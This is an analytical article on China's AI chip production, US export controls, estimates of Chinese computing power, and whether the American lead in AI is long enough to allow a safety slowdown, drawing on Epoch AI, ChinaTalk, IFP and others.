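Chinese companies don't need an American licence to buy chips from Huawei. If China could make enough good AI chips itself, controls on Nvidia's chips would matter much less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, and most are so much faster that all of Huawei's chips together will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

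### What it takes to make an AI chip

An AI chip is a package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory beside them. After designing the chip, a company needs a factory to print the dies on silicon wafers, and enough of those dies have to work. It then has to obtain the memory, join the parts together and write software that lets developers use the chip efficiently. American controls affect some of these steps much more than others:

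| Step | China's position | Main American control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and others design their own chips | Foreign factories need a licence to make advanced designs for Chinese companies |
| Printing the logic dies | SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC | China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines |
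| High-bandwidth memory | No Chinese company makes it in volume yet | Foreign makers have needed a licence to sell it to China since December 2024 |
| Packaging | A relative strength | Most of the bonding machines are uncontrolled |
| Software | Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA | None aimed at it directly |

The most advanced lithography machines print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which allows finer detail. SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Its newest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chip fits about 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

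SMIC also loses more dies to defects. The share of dies that work is the yield, which a simple model estimates as

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies with an area of 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei seems to have made its dies smaller to reduce this problem. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect rate, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but they leave less room for circuits.

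### Memory is the tightest limit

A fast logic die is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, shortens the wait. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming its supplier, although no Chinese maker produces it in volume yet.

Huawei has mostly relied on foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American control took effect, and Epoch expects them to use up the remaining stock this year. Buyers who expect a control can easily weaken it by stockpiling like this.

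SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Huawei can't turn nearly that many into finished chips because it doesn't have enough memory. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate are a version called the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that China can make in large quantities. The 950PR is best suited to processing a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

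The memory bottleneck should ease. Epoch's model assumes that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. The speed of Huawei's chips would then limit its output more than the memory supply would.

### Factories abroad

Huawei has also used foreign factories illegally. It bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company, according to Epoch. Chris McGuire, the former official who commented on the June executive order, estimates that Huawei obtained nearly 3 million Ascend dies this way in 2023 and 2024. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he suggests that TSMC may have made most or all of the dies in Huawei's 910-series chips.

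Until November 2026, TSMC could make a chip for a Chinese designer without a licence if the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed the count. (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.) A July letter to Jeffrey Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), warned that a gap in the rules for foreign factories might be letting high-end chips reach China. BIS then removed this licence-free route for Chinese designers in the same rule that restricted rented chips. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, explains that the change also affects many chips unrelated to AI, such as those for phones, cars and optical networks, if they use processes of 16 nanometres or below. Designers now need a licence or a BIS ruling that the chip is not controlled. TSMC has reportedly paused the affected orders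 but had not answered the newspaper's questions.

China has the most room to improve in packaging. Huawei plans to stack logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area, and China can still import most of the machines for this. The Dutch company Besi, which makes some of these machines, got 45% of its revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Huawei has begun stacking dies in its phone chips but doesn't plan to do so in its Ascend chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack logic dies in 2028, using a much denser process.

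### How good are the chips?

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic, but its memory is only twice as fast, at 8 terabytes a second compared with 4. If the B300 costs $40,000 and the 950DT $20,000, as Epoch assumes, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

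Huawei tries to compensate by linking many more chips. Its newest system connects up to 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This works well if software can keep most communication between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well its software does this. McGuire calculates that Huawei could build only about 600 of these systems by 2027, even if it produced chips at a much higher rate than most analysts expect. China's plentiful electricity helps it run less efficient chips, but Zilan Qian of GovAI points out that electricity can't make up for missing chips and memory.

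In the estimates from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic chips' total computing power. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had sold an estimated 470,000 AI chips by early 2026, but their combined arithmetic speed is only that of 70,500 H100s. Cambricon had sold about 170,000, equal to 44,000 H100s.

Market share figures can therefore be misleading. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips in China, a 34% share, and Huawei shipped 572,000, leaving about 740,000 for all other companies. Huawei's Eric Xu has since said that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put his company's share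 at zero, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's count unless he is excluding the weaker chips that need no licence.

### Rival estimates of Huawei's output

Estimates for the same year can differ by a factor of five. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). The Wire China described a report to the US government in which Nvidia expected Huawei to sell a million. Nvidia had an interest in a high estimate, because a strong Chinese competitor supports its case for being allowed to sell in China. Kessler had an interest in a low estimate because his bureau ran the controls, though he also warned Congress against a "false sense of security".

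According to The Decoder, an Anthropic policy paper that calls for stronger protection of the American lead uses a figure of 4% for 2026. The figure comes from another analysis, whose estimates of 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027 exactly match McGuire's high case, so it probably shouldn't count as an independent estimate.

| Estimate by | Year | Huawei's chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power | Method |
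|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 | Not given | Official statement; method not public |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | Not given | Up to 1.5 million dies, but too little memory to finish most of them |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Not given | Forecast of a competitor's sales |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Not given | Finished chips, including those with foreign parts |
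| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | About 2% | Assumed production multiplied by published chip speeds |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% | The same, with twice the production |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4% | Adds up each supply of memory |

IFP compares China with the United States instead of Huawei with Nvidia, and puts Chinese output at 1–2% of American production in 2026.

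Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A 910C contains two logic dies, so 1.5 million dies can make at most 750,000 chips. An estimate of what Huawei can make from Chinese parts will also be lower than a count of everything it ships. If Epoch is right about 2025, Kessler's figure was a quarter of the true one, perhaps partly because Huawei had stockpiled so much memory and so many foreign dies. But even a fourfold error in the number of chips makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia, because Epoch's most favourable case for Huawei in 2026 reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output.

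These comparisons use theoretical speeds, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because their software is less mature. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, though its theoretical arithmetic speed is closer to 77% of the H100's.

Epoch also calculates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This understates what China could produce alone because it leaves out the 950PR, whose slower memory can also come from China. With the 950PR included, Huawei could make about 990,000 chips using Chinese memory in 2026. At half an H100 each, they would equal about 500,000 H100s, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's output.

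Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon under any of these estimates. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China has 18 times its end-of-2026 capacity for high-bandwidth memory, but Huawei still makes only 12–18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028. Epoch thinks a breakthrough in stacking or software could change this, but probably not before 2030.

### Which models use Chinese chips?

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is the best-known Chinese model running on domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, uses those chips in its own infrastructure, and gave Huawei early access that it didn't give Nvidia. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their cloud services within hours of its release.

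Training on domestic chips has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips are beginning to power other training runs. But the patterns in published weights point to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suggests that the leading developers still prefer to train on Nvidia chips when they can get them.

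Developers can still free Nvidia chips for training by using domestic chips to serve users. A developer that uses half of its 10,000 Nvidia chips for training and half to serve customers could double its training capacity by moving those customers to Ascend chips.

### Do the controls help the industry they are meant to hold back?

In written remarks to Congress in December 2026, Jensen Huang repeated his argument that a ban on chip sales would strengthen Chinese chipmakers, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports. Chinese state media also make this argument. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* claims that years of controls have "accelerated" China's efforts to do without American chips. Both have a motive, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips and Beijing wants the controls to look futile. Amodei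 argues that selling chips to China would instead boost its domestic industry.

The argument combines three claims that need different evidence.

**Controls have very likely raised demand for Chinese chips.** Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% in the year to the first half of 2026, and Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. But the AI boom would have caused some of this growth anyway. CXMT's revenue rose more than sevenfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. So did the operating profit of its South Korean competitor SK hynix, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). SK hynix grew without American controls keeping foreign competitors out of its home market.

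Higher demand doesn't help a chip designer that can't get its chips made. When the November rule took effect, shares in the Chinese designer Enflame fell 20% in a day, and those of MetaX fell almost 15%. By 1 December, shares in suppliers of Huawei's Ascend chips and in Chinese makers of chip equipment were rising, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt designers that might depend on foreign factories and help companies that supply Chinese production.

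**Beijing would have funded some of its chip industry even without export controls.** CXMT started in 2016 with government money, six years before the first broad controls on AI chips. Beijing's spending before the controls can't show how much it would have spent later without them.

Beijing may also be restricting the H200 to help domestic chipmakers. Nvidia disclosed some of these restrictions in an August 2026 filing. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reports that Chinese authorities were telling companies to switch to domestic chips, but it also attributes delays in H200 deliveries to customs disputes and American conditions. IFP had predicted that Beijing would create artificial demand for domestic chips even if Nvidia could sell freely.

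In December 2025, McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a tactic to get permission to buy better chips. But Washington then allowed the much stronger H200, and Beijing restricted that too. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell chips, but a wish for self-reliance now explains its behaviour better. If that is right, selling China more chips would do less to keep it dependent on Nvidia than Huang suggests.

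**Export controls limit the equipment Chinese chipmakers can buy.** The evidence is strong, and even Chinese sources support part of it. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, the Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. SMIC can afford more factories, and its total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but it can't buy the machines it would need to match TSMC's best processes. The limit is weaker for packaging, because most packaging machines aren't controlled. It may weaken further if Chinese companies learn to build advanced lithography machines, which Epoch doesn't expect before 2030.

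Controls on chips therefore send customers to Huawei, while controls on equipment and memory stop Huawei from serving all of them. The United States could relax the chip controls and keep the others. That policy is compatible with Huang's argument, but it would quickly give China a lot of computing power. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year. That would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output, and McGuire estimates that China couldn't make as much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029.

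The controls may help Huawei most with software, because improving it doesn't require the chipmaking machines China lacks. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI developers have spent years finding its faults. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they will find the faults in Huawei's software too and help fix them. Those improvements would last even if Washington later lifted the controls.

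### Adding up China's computing power

China's total computing power has four sources:

total = licensed chips + smuggled chips + rented chips abroad + domestic chips

ChinaTalk estimated each of them in spring 2026, mostly for chips acquired by the end of 2025. It converted every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. This table gives its figures in thousands, and shows what the total would be without the smuggled chips and with twice as many domestic ones:

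| | Estimate | No smuggled chips | Twice the domestic chips | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | 460 | 460 | 460 | 460 |
| Smuggled | 452 | 0 | 452 | 0 |
| Rented | 1,026 | 1,026 | 1,026 | 1,026 |
| Domestic | 904 | 904 | 1,808 | 1,808 |
| **Total** | **2,842** | **2,390** | **3,746** | **3,294** |
| Change | | −16% | +32% | +16% |

Doubling China's stock of domestic chips would add twice as much computing power as removing its smuggled chips would take away. But stopping smuggling now would only keep new chips out, not remove those already in China. ChinaTalk estimates that about 312,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in during 2025. Huawei's 2026 output alone is about 880,000, so doubling a year's domestic production would also have a larger effect than stopping a year's smuggling.

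Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the total. Without them, the total would fall by 36%, to about 1.8 million, so the November rule on remote access could matter more than a complete end to smuggling. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for rented chips, which would put the total between 2.5 million and 10.8 million if the other three figures stayed the same. The smuggled amount is also disputed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000, which would raise the total to about 3.05 million.

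ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million for the total. A separate analysis for ChinaTalk estimated the total from the computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The analysis describes this method as less precise, so the close match may be partly luck. China's official figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection of 1,037 quintillion 16-bit operations a second by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million, but a quarter of those were smuggled and might not appear in an official count.

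Even the higher totals look small compared with current American production. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about eight times the total in ChinaTalk's estimate. If Huawei doubled its 2026 output, the extra chips would equal about two weeks of Nvidia's production. Nvidia sells worldwide, but American developers get a large share of its chips. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.

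## How far the American lead allows a slowdown

American developers have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, but according to Freedom Bunker, Dario Amodei wrote in his November essay that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September he had written, in a passage that Qian quotes, that pacing "within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states. If democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them.

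His argument has three steps:

1. Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.
2. Export controls and measures against distillation make the lead longer.
3. Democracies should therefore keep the controls tight so that they can afford to slow down.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants domestic rules to be accompanied by chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that he also supports the three bills before Congress.

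Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but the American lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months, is mostly too short for that. The remaining time would have to come from a longer lead, a rival that also slows down, or an agreement.

Some rules also use up the lead much faster than others. In the earlier illustration, a 60-day waiting period slowed a company by 14% when each generation took six months, a loss of about 1.7 months of progress a year. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last about four years, assuming Chinese developers advanced as fast as the American company did before the rule. If AI shortened each generation to a month, the same wait would halve the company's speed and use up the lead in 14 months.

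Many safety rules are far less demanding than a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* discusses proposals that the largest companies should publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models could. It calls these "relatively cheap asks".

### Measuring the lead

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two meanings of the gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, because the other requires a forecast.

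Amodei's first step depends on how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level. That can be very different from how long ago American developers were at today's Chinese level. If American developers made the last seven months of progress twice as fast as Chinese developers can, Chinese developers will need 14 months to catch up to that level. They could also need less than seven months, since repeating a known result is usually easier than finding it.

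In Epoch AI's comparison of models up to December 2025, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones on its general capabilities index, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects later estimates, including one from Mozilla for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

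| Estimate | Months behind | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Best American and Chinese models on a general index |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 3 to 6 | Open-weight models and the frontier |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 | GLM 5.3 from China and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Up to 9 | Possible gap after tighter limits on rented chips and distillation |
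| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 | Leading American companies and Chinese models |

Government tests are more detailed but less current. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the largest gap in programming and hacking. CAISI did not convert these results into a lead in months. The UK's AISI also tests hacking, but a lead in one skill can be longer or shorter than the general lead.

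The length of the American lead depends on whether it is counted from when a company has a model or from when it releases it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026, and that Amodei thinks this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the think tank IAPS that a Chinese model will match Mythos in about February 2027. If that is right, the lead is about 12 months counted from February 2026, but only about eight counted from the June release. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu has promised a comparable model before the end of 2026, which would shorten both figures.

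Nearly all these estimates rely on benchmarks, so a slowdown limited by the lead again depends on tests that become less useful over time and that developers can train for. A Chinese company can make the lead look shorter by training its models for popular benchmarks, and an American company can do the same by keeping its best model unreleased. The people who run a benchmark can also change the measured lead by changing their method. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on the added tests.

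The measured lead also changes abruptly whenever somebody releases a strong model. Aqib Zakaria said on ChinaTalk's podcast *Kimi and Xi* that Americans had seemed to be pulling further ahead for months before Kimi K3 came out in July, and that afterwards "everyone in the US AI community" was "a little bit afraid". If a law let companies slow down only while an index showed a long enough lead, its requirements could therefore change within a week.

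### How many months does extra computing power buy?

Computing power offers a way to estimate the lead without testing any model. Suppose American developers have eight times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and the amount used at the frontier grows fivefold a year. If Chinese computing power grows at the same rate, the gap in time is

months = 12 × ln(American advantage) ÷ ln(growth per year)

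With an eightfold advantage and fivefold annual growth, this gives about 15 months. With the 16-fold advantage that IFP estimates, it gives about 21 months.

IFP's own figure is only 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based it on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. To get 13 months from the formula, the growth rate would have to be about thirteenfold a year, so the choice of conversion matters a great deal. This table applies both rates to smaller advantages:

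| American advantage | Lead if growth is fivefold a year | Lead at IFP's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 21 months | 13 months |
| 8 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |

Each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by the same number of months, about five at fivefold annual growth or a little over three at IFP's rate. American developers could therefore give up half their computing power and keep most of the lead.

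The measured gap of six or seven months is much shorter than either estimate for a 16-fold advantage. At IFP's rate, Americans would need only four times as much computing power to have a lead of that length. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers make up the difference by using their chips more efficiently. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to make more discoveries about software, since they can run fewer experiments. More likely, Chinese developers save time by following American ones.

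### How Chinese developers keep up

Distillation is the best-documented way of following American developers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) summarised evidence that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. Anthropic identified three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, that had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. It judged these to be distillation attempts, which would break its terms of service.

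MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the interactions and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges that also targeted software engineering. If these accounts are accurate, Chinese developers are focusing their copying on the area that matters most for automating AI research.

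American companies have started to hide their models' full reasoning and to block suspicious requests. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests distillers collect 90–99% less data as a result. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round these defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through servers abroad, and some sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

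Coding ability is especially hard to protect from distillation. When a customer uses Claude to write software, most of the important actions, such as editing files and running tests, happen on the customer's computer. A distiller can record those actions without seeing Claude's reasoning, then run the code to check whether it works.

Distillation helps most with skills for which a developer lacks its own training methods, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which calls the benefits "very jagged". Interconnected adds that China's big technology companies depend on distillation less than independent developers do, because they have data from their other businesses.

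Chinese developers can follow in other ways too. A company that waits a few months can buy much the same specialised training data and practice tasks for much less money. Spies can steal model weights or methods. Developers also learn from published research, and sometimes just from seeing that an approach works. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach could work at scale. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

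Following the leader is less useful for overtaking it than for catching up. Epoch AI lists three ways for a company with little computing power to keep up: find better methods faster than its rivals, reproduce their innovations, or use rivals' models to produce training data (distillation). Only the first gives it a real chance of passing the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he said distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it "difficult to truly surpass" Claude. The Information, however, reported that ByteDance imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House.

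### If American companies slowed down

Amodei's first step assumes that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed if American ones slowed down. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk challenged this, estimating that China is 6 to 7 months behind now but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The analysis calls following American work "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

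The estimate rests largely on IFP's work. IFP estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 months, or half, of the 13-month lead that the difference in computing power should produce. It bases this on experiments such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1. The result fits the measured gap well, but ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce and says other estimates vary widely.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what developers can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk concludes that America would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. For example, the table above shows that if American companies went from 16 times China's computing power to eight times, a 13-month lead would shrink to about 10 months at IFP's rate.

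A lasting freeze is riskier because China could catch up. If American computing power stayed fixed at 16 times China's current level and China's doubled every year, China would match it in four years. If China's grew fivefold every year, it would take only 21 months. Export controls matter much more under such a freeze because they affect how fast China's computing power can grow.

In the other kind of slowdown, companies keep developing new models but release them later. ChinaTalk argues that this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy. Later release could also be combined with limits on computing power.

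Suppose American companies now hold a new model for two months before releasing it, and Chinese developers match it seven months after the release. The best Chinese model is then nine months behind the best American one. If American companies hold every model for another six months, the result depends on how much Chinese developers rely on released models:

| Reliance on released American models | Gap between released models | Gap between the best models, released or not |
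|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 months | 15 months |
| Half | 4 months | 12 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |

American companies keep their real lead in every row because they never stop developing. For the same reason, delaying releases wouldn't reduce the danger of models that companies use internally, and ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. The companies would also lose sales. Customers might find a Chinese model nearly as good as the best American one they could buy, although ChinaTalk argues that the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers.

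The analysis's headline figures don't fully reflect its author's view. He believes the American lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American companies hold models back while Chinese ones tend to rush them out. He also suspects that Chinese companies gain more than 6.5 months by following American ones. With both adjustments, China would be about nine months behind now and more than 15 months behind without American help.

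A more serious weakness is that China could come to rely less on American models. If ByteDance really gives up distillation, or if American companies block it, delaying releases would slow Chinese developers less. This complicates Amodei's second step, because measures against distillation should lengthen the lead but would also weaken one of the ways an American slowdown holds China back.

China could also narrow the gap by concentrating its computing power. The AI Futures Project sketched a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's AI computing power and puts two-thirds of it into a single national project. That project would have 10% of the world's total, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company. In the table above, an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times corresponds to five months or less. The scenario deliberately makes several assumptions in China's favour, but it shows that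 the leading American company can be only a little ahead even when the United States has a large national advantage.

Limits on automated research are the hardest to judge by converting a fixed advantage in computing power into months, because AI that speeds up research changes the rate of progress itself. If American companies obeyed a waiting period and Chinese developers automated their own research without one, China's advantage would grow with every generation of models. The timing depends on when Chinese models become good enough to do the research.

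However, Chinese regulators might not leave their companies free to rush ahead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held up releases for three to six months in 2023 while officials wrote rules for generative AI and granted the first approvals. Developers still have to run and submit many tests, mostly on political and social content. Sheehan thinks this system could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks comparatively smoothly. ChinaTalk's scenarios for a Chinese Mythos cite a July 2026 Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. So officials could slow public releases for their own reasons while letting companies continue development internally.

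### Would any lead be long enough?

Amodei's third step assumes that governments would use a longer lead to slow down, which Qian doubts. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that tighter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody gave a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

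Officials' statements fit her account. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip played on a Brookings podcast, said China was "trailing substantially" and that America wanted to keep its lead. They described the size of the lead differently, but neither treated it as time that America could use to work on safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

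Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. When benchmarks show a comfortable lead, people point to other Chinese strengths, such as talent or data. She argues that many of these don't matter much at the frontier. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's large stock of raw data is most useful in pretraining, the first stage of training, but SemiAnalysis expects pretraining to use 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024.

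A legislature could answer Qian by setting a threshold in advance, for instance by requiring a waiting period whenever the lead exceeds six months. But the law would have to name an index for measuring the lead, and companies that disliked the wait would then have a reason to make the lead look shorter. A Chinese developer could also suspend the American safety rule by scoring high enough on that index to bring the measured lead below the threshold.

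Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think it is wrong to describe AI development as a race. They see no finish line like the one in the race to the Moon, only a continuing competition in which knowledge spreads and leads are temporary. Racing ahead can also help the rival by giving it better models and methods to copy. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but don't think it justifies failing to weigh AI's costs and benefits as is done for other technologies.

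Arbel and Tokson consider two possible exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography have lasted for decades because these technologies depend on factories and practical knowledge that are hard to copy. AI depends on chips made with that lithography, so at least part of the American advantage may last. The other is recursive self-improvement, which could turn a short lead into a permanent one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. METR's evidence from Anthropic makes that expectation less certain than it was when they wrote in May, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

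Even a temporary lead might matter if a government could use it to disable a rival's defences. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei has asserted more than shown that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Amodei would need to explain which capabilities matter, how large an advantage is decisive, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. Without these answers, nobody can say how much harm would come from slowing down for a month too long.

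### Talks with Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would avoid the limit in Amodei's first step, because both countries would slow down. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. Amodei applauded the American steps and wants the United States to pursue coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

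Chinese state newspapers were hostile to pacing. China Daily called Amodei's September proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Global Times called it an attempt to "curb China's AI development" through technological barriers and monopolies over regulation, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their suspicion has some basis, because Amodei openly wants to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, and an agreement that slowed both countries equally would preserve that lead.

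Beijing acknowledges the risks of AI despite its hostility to Amodei's plan. Xi said in July that AI must always remain "under human control". On the podcast, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium argued that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Chinese officials and scholars also object to the American campaign against distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique.

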